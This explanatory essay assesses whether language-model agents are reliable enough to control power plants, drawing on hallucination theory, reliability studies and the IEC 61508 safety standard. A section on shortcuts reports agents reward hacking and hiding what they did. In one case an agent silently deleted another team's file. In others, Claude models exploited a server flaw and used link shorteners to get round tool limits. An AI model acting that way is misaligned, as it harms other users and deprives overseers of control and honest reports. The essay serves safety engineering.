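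The word "hallucination" can also be misleading in this theory. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, notes that the framework has no notion of truth in the ordinary sense. In its example, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Such a statement could be true, and even a false one might have no effect on a plant.

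### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

They argue that commercial models still guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

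"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90 percent, the deduction is nine points, so a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right loses six points on average, instead of gaining 0.3 with no deduction. The paper discusses basing the penalty on the harm an error would do in practice, but rejects this for general tests because the harm differs between applications. A power company has one application, so it could set the threshold according to the harm an error would do there. It would still have to check that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and further training can weaken that match. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

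Some testers have changed their grading since then. The main index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on a factual test called AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to avoiding hallucination on it. In a separate index for models that make decisions, Artificial Analysis (2026) scores each answer on its correctness and the model's confidence, so a confident error lowers the score more than a hesitant one.

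The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly. It is the percentage of those questions to which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the rate was 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 28 percent for GLM-5.2.

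By November, the best rate was far lower. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2 percent on a revised version of the test, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly (Voss, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, 2026). If it got exactly 45 out of 100 questions right, it would have answered about two of the remaining 55 wrongly and declined about 53. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first by accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

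These questions test what a model remembers, so the rates don't carry over to an agent that reads live instruments. The rates do show that developers can make a model much more willing to decline. Someone loses a little time when a model declines in office work, but a power plant keeps running while its control agent declines, so the designers must decide in advance what the software does next. It could keep the last set point, call an operator or shut the plant down. Keeping the last set point may be dangerous if conditions are changing quickly.

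### Small probabilities and rare emergencies

Another answer to the diagonal argument is that errors are inevitable but can be made unlikely. Suzuki, He and colleagues proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (February 2025) that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be brought as close to zero as one likes, although the model still errs on infinitely many inputs.

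The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a very small probability. If a whole number is picked at random so that 1 has a probability of one half, 2 has one quarter, 3 has one eighth, and so on, the chance of picking a number above 20 is less than one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

The proof uses an algorithm that simply memorises its training examples. It returns the stored answer if it has seen the input before and an empty text if it has not. With enough examples, it will have seen nearly everything that is likely to come up. This requires three conditions:

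- The training inputs are independent samples from the same distribution as the inputs in use.
- Every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. To say in advance how many are enough, one must also know roughly how often long inputs occur.

A plant easily meets the condition on length because it has a fixed number of instruments. But fifty instruments with ten possible readings each give 10⁵⁰ possible inputs, too many for any memorising algorithm to cover. Suzuki and colleagues also show that if nothing is known about the structure of the problem, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They don't conclude that real models need that much data, because language has regularities that a model can exploit. Plants have regularities too, since nearby readings usually call for the same action, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model has learned them correctly.

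Rare emergencies make the first condition a serious problem. Suppose an agent receives new readings every minute, and a certain emergency happens for one hour in 10,000 years. Only about one input in 88 million then comes from the emergency, so an agent that is wrong on all of those inputs and right on all others has that same error probability. This might well count as statistically negligible, although the agent fails whenever the emergency occurs.

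Engineers can add emergencies to the training data with a simulator. The theorem could then apply to the simulated emergencies, but its guarantee covers real ones only as far as the simulator reproduces them accurately. The condition on answers is also hard to meet for an unforeseen accident, because experts may not know the right response. Suzuki and his co-authors accept that whether small error probabilities matter depends on the field. They compare hallucinations with the rare failures that engineers tolerate in data compression. But the rarity of a compression failure does not make it more likely to do harm, whereas the rarest conditions in a plant include the most dangerous ones.

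### Possible errors, frequent errors and dangerous errors

The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate three claims about an agent: that it errs on some input, that it errs at a rate above r, and that it errs dangerously within a stated operating range. The operating range is the plant conditions in which the company proposes to use the agent.

Consider three imaginary agents that choose the power output of a reactor. Each makes 100,000 decisions a year, or about one every five minutes.

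| Agent | Errs on some input? | Wrong decisions per year | Dangerous decisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Agent A is wrong only on readings that the instruments cannot produce. Agent B is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, but only by asking for slightly less power than the grid needs. Agent C is wrong only once in 100,000 decisions, but its mistake is to raise the power while a coolant pump is failing.

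Suppose that the company may allow no more than one dangerous decision in 10,000 years. The diagonal argument applies to all three agents, so the company has to choose among them by other means, such as the error rate, which is an upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors. An agent makes a billion decisions in 10,000 years, so one with fewer than one error per billion would meet the limit even if every error were dangerous. Agent B's error rate is far higher, and the company could accept it only by showing that its errors are harmless. Agent C is a hundred times more accurate than B but still exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000. The company might still use C in a narrower range of conditions, for example by handing control to a conventional controller at the first sign of pump trouble.

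An average error rate can be especially misleading for a protection system. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown in one minute of the year, an agent that never shuts it down is right in 525,599 of the 525,600 minutes. Safety standards therefore set limits on dangerous failures rather than on errors in general.

### Worn valves and surprising mistakes

Physical components such as valves and relays also fail sometimes, and power plants use them anyway. If a relief valve fails to open once in a thousand attempts, engineers can install a second one beside it. If the failures are independent and either valve can relieve the pressure alone, both fail together only once in a million attempts.

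The best reply is that hardware fails in familiar ways, while a model's errors are systematic and hard to foresee. Valves corrode and wear, and engineers use records from many similar valves to decide when to inspect or replace one. A model's errors come from its training, so every copy has the same weaknesses. If two copies always fail in the same one emergency out of a thousand, the second adds no protection. Conventional software has this problem too, but engineers can keep a safety program short enough to inspect line by line, which they can't do with a model's billions of learned parameters.

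Recent tests support the reply's point about foresight. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the tasks right on a single attempt, and each solved at least one task in every family. But on average they were consistently right across repeated attempts and variants in only 85.8 percent of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

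These figures overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built each family from a task that at least one older model had already failed. They still show that success on one task is weak evidence of success on a near copy. An engineer who sees an agent handle a falling water level correctly cannot assume it will do so again when the alarms arrive in a different order.

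The results also suggest that some errors are random, since a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Voting, as in the 20-disk puzzle, can catch random errors but not systematic ones. A company cannot rely on people to notice the errors that remain. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that obvious mistakes have become less common, but the remaining ones sound convincing and users miss them.

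Some of the risk depends on how the agent gets its information. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. An agent avoids this weakness if the plant's computer sends it the pressure as a number, so that it doesn't have to read a gauge from a camera image.

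## How reliable are current agents when measured?

The theorems don't determine an agent's actual error rate, so it has to be measured. Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks completed, based on a single attempt at each task. An engineer can't tell from that figure whether the agent would succeed again on the same task, or how much damage it does when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such properties separately. The researchers, all at Princeton University, released the paper in February and later revised it to include newer models for the International Conference on Machine Learning.

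### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues looked at what aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries mean by reliability. They found the same four concerns under different names and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
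| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats or tool names change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent stays within its rules, and how severe the violations are |

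The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent could still have a high average.

The most important metric for this dispute is outcome consistency. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

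consistency = (2p − 1)².

The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If the agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give only 0.04. The final figure is the average over all tasks. It is rough because five runs are so few that an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

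An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 has an accuracy of 80 percent and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each of the 100 tasks in four runs out of five has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.36. A company could give the first agent the 80 tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but it could not safely give the second agent any of the tasks.

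Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two existing collections of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service clerk who can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

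Each agent made 955 ordinary runs, five per task. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. If a search returns an error message, for example, a robust agent tries again or uses another source, while a fragile one may conclude that there is nothing to find. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a separate language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

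### What improved and what barely did

The models became much more accurate over the 24 months the study covers, but their overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, although they can't exclude other explanations.

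Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, especially in the Claude models. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Most of the remaining violations were low or moderate in severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

Outcome consistency stayed low. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The order often doesn't matter when a clerk looks up a booking and a refund policy, but in a power plant, starting a pump before opening its suction valve can wreck the pump.

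The agents also made little progress at telling likely failures from likely successes, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. Good calibration doesn't make up for this. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence in every diagnosis and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator decide which diagnosis to check. The proposal by Kalai and colleagues to let models answer only above a confidence threshold has the same weakness, since any threshold would let through either all of this agent's diagnoses or none.

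Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed, though the tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Many were still sensitive to rewording, and Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle real technical faults better than a paraphrase. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

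The inconsistency of current agents may be temporary, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this is true only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. The case for improvement is somewhat stronger than they allow, because by their own formula an agent with an average accuracy of a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 percent. Further gains in accuracy will therefore raise consistency, and the study doesn't cover models released after the middle of 2026. But an agent with a consistency of 0.96 may still fail at any task once in a hundred attempts, which is a lot for a job with hundreds of decisions a day.

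They also consider the objection that consistency is sometimes undesirable, as in a brainstorming tool, and reply that users can weight each metric to suit their needs. Users in a control room would give consistency a great deal of weight.

The authors name several limits of the study. Its two collections of tasks are a narrow sample, the choice of metrics is partly subjective, and the language model that judged safety makes mistakes. They also tested each collection with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. This matters for Sikka's argument because he concedes that components around a model can overcome its limits. The study measured the models' reliability in two ordinary agents, and a better scaffold might change the result considerably.

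### Why the same input can produce different answers

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even at zero, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

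A forward pass contains billions of operations, which the chips carry out in parallel. How they divide and order the work can vary with the number of other requests the server is processing, and the rounding varies as a result. The differences are tiny and usually leave the same token most likely, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. If the agent writes "restart" instead of "inspect", everything it does next may differ, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

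Some of the variation in the study may have been ordinary randomness. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so the researchers used the providers' defaults. For the other models, they warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would at the settings that give the best accuracy.

A power company could avoid the rounding problem by running a model on its own computers with a fixed order of operations. Identical inputs would then give identical outputs, so investigators could replay an incident exactly. But a plant almost never produces the same input twice. When two options are nearly tied, a pressure reading of 15.51 megapascals instead of 15.50 can change which one the model picks, just as a rounding error can. The agent might therefore still treat two practically identical situations differently.

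### Small errors over many steps

Most jobs for an agent take many steps, and small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the probability that all 1,000 steps of a job succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 99 times out of 100, an agent could make only about one error per 100,000 steps. An agent that adjusts a plant every five minutes takes 1,000 steps in three and a half days.

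This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Suppose an agent still errs in one step out of 1,000 on average, but its errors are concentrated in one out of every ten 1,000-step jobs, with ten errors in that job. Then 90 percent of the jobs succeed instead of 37 percent, though retrying the failed job probably won't help. If errors are independent but the agent tests its work and repairs nine out of ten of them, it also completes about 90 percent of 1,000-step jobs successfully.

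The best data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon, which is a task length measured by the time human experts need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50 percent horizon, and four times out of five on tasks at its 80 percent horizon.

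The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple rule could explain the results. An agent would have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50 percent horizon, h, would then be a half-life, and the probability of completing a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h). The 80 percent horizon would therefore be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth, and the 99.9 percent horizon about one seven-hundredth.

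METR's figures fit a constant failure rate only loosely. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results quoted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant failure rate would have put the 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than its performance on long ones would suggest. One would expect this if some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length, so that the model fails at them almost every time.

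A statistical re-analysis also counts against a constant error rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, a 30-minute task would be much harder than a 2-minute one. The flat stretch also makes an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes very uncertain, because a slight change in a model's ability could move the horizon a long way.

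Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50 percent horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had already solved most of METR's tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

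The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

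Applying Ord's rule to the 12-hour horizon gives a 99.9 percent horizon of roughly one minute. If that doubled every 131 days, it would reach eight hours, the length of a shift, in a little over three years. A plant with three shifts a day has 1,095 shifts a year, so one failure in 1,000 would still mean about one failed shift a year. The rule is too simple for this to be a forecast, and the tasks are software tasks, but the estimate illustrates how far a 50 percent success rate is from the reliability that unattended work requires.

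Errors don't have to compound, however. The voting system that Meyerson and colleagues used on the 20-disk puzzle removed errors before they could accumulate. Engineers could likewise divide some plant procedures into small steps with one right answer each, but they could seldom divide a diagnosis this way.

Many control tasks also have built-in correction. If an agent opens a valve slightly too far, the water level rises, and the agent can close the valve again after the next reading. A thousand such decisions don't all have to be right. The risk depends on how likely a wrong decision is to do damage before the agent, another system or a person reverses it. If an agent wrongly disconnects a pump during an emergency, there may be no time to reverse the decision.

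### Shortcuts and unintended actions

An agent can also fail by meeting the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the rewards that models receive in training for achieving a goal. For example, an agent might change the test that scores its work instead of doing the work.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing independent measurements of this behaviour in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

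OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

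A seventy-eightfold difference between models on the same tasks is hard to explain by the transformer architecture, which they broadly share. Training and design evidently matter a great deal, so agents may improve without a new architecture. But even the best rate is one run in 125, on ordinary tasks that gave the agent little reason to cheat.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent among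 agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest.

This is a problem for any plan to improve reliability by using several agents, since a second agent, like a second relief valve, adds much protection only if it fails independently of the first. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong probability that they all fail. Vaid's results suggest that agents with a shared log may fail together even more often, because one agent's bad solution becomes an example for the others.

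Developers have seen unintended actions outside artificial scenarios too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real systems. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw. It submitted a sensitive form on a website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

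Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

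The link-shortening case is the most instructive one for plant designers because the agent got past the tool's limit by a method the limit didn't cover. An agent in a plant might likewise respond to a blocked command by looking for another with the same effect. A restriction therefore has to apply to the effect on the equipment, whichever command produces it, and the agent must have no way to change the restriction.

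Reports like this one can't show how often such things happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints from users about misbehaving agents, and a language model classified 121 of them as severe. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident. Pan and colleagues point out that incident counts can't be converted into failure rates unless someone also records how much the system was used.

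### From office tasks to plant control

For office work in a power company, the evidence is fairly direct, because the tests use similar tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. Such models can still be useful when a person reviews their output, which Rabanser and colleagues say is why coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant but not an acceptable autonomous system.

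The findings on discrimination are the most relevant to an agent that advises operators, because an operator can tolerate some bad advice if the agent is noticeably less confident when it is wrong. The GAIA results give no assurance that it will be, but better results on τ-bench suggest that agents may do better with a fixed set of tools and rules, which is closer to control-room work.

These failure rates are a poor guide to how often agents would fail in supervisory and direct control. All the tasks behind METR's original time horizons came from software engineering or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Some differences between those tasks and plant control would raise the failure rate, and others would lower it.

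A power plant is in some ways a much easier environment for an agent than the open web. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they couldn't apply this definition to general agents, because such agents may encounter any web page or instruction and nobody has settled what counts as a failure. A plant's designers, by contrast, know which instruments the agent will read and which commands it can give, and they can define a failure as, say, a pressure outside its permitted range. An agent built for such a narrow job could be far more reliable than a general assistant.

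In other ways, the tests make the agents look more reliable than they are. They contain few situations as rare as a serious plant emergency, and none where a mistake would do as much harm. A wrong refund, for example, does limited harm, and the researchers can start the next run. The tests are also too small to detect rare failures. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would probably complete all 955 ordinary runs of the Princeton study without a failure, so the study probably couldn't distinguish it from a much better agent.

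The kinds of failure seen in tests carry over to a plant better than the failure rates do. Near-ties between tokens, sensitivity to wording and the tendency to work around a restriction come from the model and its training, so an engineer should expect them in a plant until tests on that plant's equipment show otherwise. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on unimportant tasks is a sign of worse trouble when more is at stake. Faisal describes some support for this view from Anthropic researchers, who found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

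These measurements are therefore a good reason not to connect a general-purpose agent directly to a plant's valves and pumps. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that can issue only a short list of commands, each checked by a separate system. Experiments on simulated plants are a better guide to that kind of agent.

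## What do safety standards demand of plant control?

In the tests described so far, even the best agent cheated in about one run in 125, and agents often failed at tasks they had solved on an earlier attempt. Whether such rates rule agents out of power plants depends on how rarely the equipment there must fail. For equipment that prevents accidents, many industries use IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Nuclear engineers have a related family of standards with stricter rules on design. Both limit how often equipment may fail and regulate how people specify, check and change it. Greater accuracy would help a language model meet the failure limits, but it would help much less with the rules on specifying, checking and changing equipment.

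### How a safety function gets its grade

A safety function is a single protective action, such as closing the fuel valve when boiler pressure gets too high. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university textbook chapter, describes how engineers decide how reliable the function has to be. They estimate how often each kind of accident would happen without the function and how much harm it would do. The function must then be reliable enough to reduce that risk to the level that the company or the authorities accept.

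For a function that seldom has to act, the calculation is

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

A demand is a time when the safety function has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to. Suppose the boiler pressure gets too high once a year and the company accepts one burst boiler in 200 years. The function may then fail at most once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005.

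The standard divides such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It defines the levels by the probability of failure on demand for functions that act less than once a year on average (low-demand mode), and by the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or all the time. The following table combines two tables from Part 1 of the standard, one for each mode. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

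| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

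The boiler function belongs in SIL 2. A function meets SIL 4 if it fails in fewer than one in 10,000 demands. Rabanser and colleagues put the SIL 4 limit at one in 100,000, which is ten times too strict. According to Lundteigen, engineers regard a failure probability below one in 100,000 as unrealistic and redesign the plant if it seems to need one. Some industries avoid even SIL 4 for that reason, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

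An agent that sets a reactor's power every five minutes makes 12 decisions an hour. If a single bad decision could cause an accident, SIL 1 would allow fewer than one dangerous decision in 1.2 million, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 1.2 billion. The limit of one dangerous decision in 10,000 years, which the imaginary agents A, B and C had to meet, is close to the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

### Control with a protection system behind it

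Most control decisions cannot cause an accident by themselves, because a separate protection system acts when control fails. IEC 61508 therefore requires a safety integrity level (SIL) for the protection system but not for the control system, provided that the company doesn't rely too much on the control system for safety. Unless the company builds the control system to the standard too, its risk calculations must assume that the system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

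If a control system fails dangerously once in 11 years and the protection system behind it misses one demand in 1,000, an accident happens about once in 11,000 years. An agent that chooses set points could fail dangerously as often as the control system without making the plant less safe. At that rate, only about one of its decisions in 1.2 million could be dangerous, but most bad set-point decisions are harmless or easy to reverse.

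If a worse agent triggered the protection system ten times a year, the same calculation would give one accident a century. The protection function would also move from low-demand to high-demand mode, where periodic testing helps less. Technicians who test a valve every six months can often find a hidden fault before the plant needs the valve, but not if the plant needs it every five weeks.

The multiplication is valid only if control and protection fail independently. An agent could break this condition without sending a command to the protection system. For example, a maintenance agent might draft a work plan that takes two redundant cooling pumps out of service in the same week. IEC 61508 requires plant owners to have other measures whenever a safety function is unavailable, so the plan needs careful review even though drafting it is only office work.

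Some plants also rely on continuous control for safety. Lundteigen explains that the control functions themselves then fall under the standard and need a SIL, as is common in machinery and railway signalling.

### Why software needs more than a failure rate

Unlike wear in a valve, a programming error is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. The standard calls such errors systematic faults. Lundteigen points out that calculated failure probabilities omit some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data and assumptions. The SIL therefore also determines how much care the developers must take, which is the only part of it that really applies to software. Part 3 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets these requirements for each phase of development.

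Part 3 rates dozens of techniques at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. A draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) rated formal proof as neutral at SIL 1, recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommended at SIL 4. The current edition advises programmers at every SIL to avoid features that are hard to verify, such as recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself. Manufacturers turn this advice into rules for their own products. ABB, which makes industrial controllers, prohibits loops in safety programs written in one of its languages and permits another language only up to SIL 2.

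The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, describes three levels of rigour for evidence. At the lowest, developers can rely on judgement or field trials. The middle level requires objective criteria, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests covered. The highest requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The guide's minimum is the lowest level for SIL 1 and 2, the middle level where available for SIL 3, and the highest level available for SIL 4. A language model's good benchmark score would reach the middle level only if someone could show what share of possible situations the benchmark's tasks covered, which nobody can do for a general agent.

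Under the standard, an independent person may be enough to do the checking for SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. After a change to the software, developers must work out which parts it affects and check those again. With conventional software, this may be a few modules. Retraining can change all of a model's parameters, so the company would have to test the whole model again. It could avoid this by keeping one version for many years, but would then miss the improvements in later ones.

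These methods do not guarantee a particular failure rate, and IEC warned in the 1997 draft that selecting techniques from its tables does not ensure the required integrity. Experts judged which techniques suit each SIL, mostly with programs that people write line by line in mind. They chose these techniques because tests alone can miss faults that appear only in rare conditions, which is a reason to apply them even to a model that performs well in tests.

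Engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s, when programmable controllers arrived and many doubted that they should replace relays in safety systems. According to Lundteigen, they worried that software was less transparent than wiring, that faults could stay hidden for a long time, that changes were easy to make and might introduce new faults, and that there was no accepted way to develop safety-critical programs. IEC 61508 was largely a response to these concerns. This suggests that standards can eventually accommodate a technology that safety engineers distrust. But the standards accommodated programmable controllers by restricting their programs enough that people could check them, and nobody knows how to simplify a large language model in that way.

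### How IEC 61508 rates artificial intelligence

IEC 61508-3 mentions AI in one row of its software architecture table, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The 1997 draft rated this technique neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, reports the same ratings in the 2010 edition.

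Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, but the row is less strict than that. Under the standard's definition, a developer who uses a "not recommended" technique must explain why in the safety plan and agree the explanation with the assessor. The row also covers only one use of AI, correcting faults in a running system. According to the post by Analog Devices, Part 7 of the standard even suggests that AI-based systems could efficiently support supervisory actions.

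Lundteigen names four properties that the standard expects of all safety software but that are difficult to achieve with AI, which helps explain her reading.

- **A correct specification.** Developers of conventional software write down what it must do. The specification of a trained model is implicit in its training data.
- **Freedom from design faults.** Reviewers can read a program's code, but they cannot check a model's parameters in the same way.
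- **Simplicity.** The functions must be simple enough for people to verify them fully.
- **Predictable behaviour.** The system must perform as specified every time, and a model may do something unexpected if its training data were incomplete.

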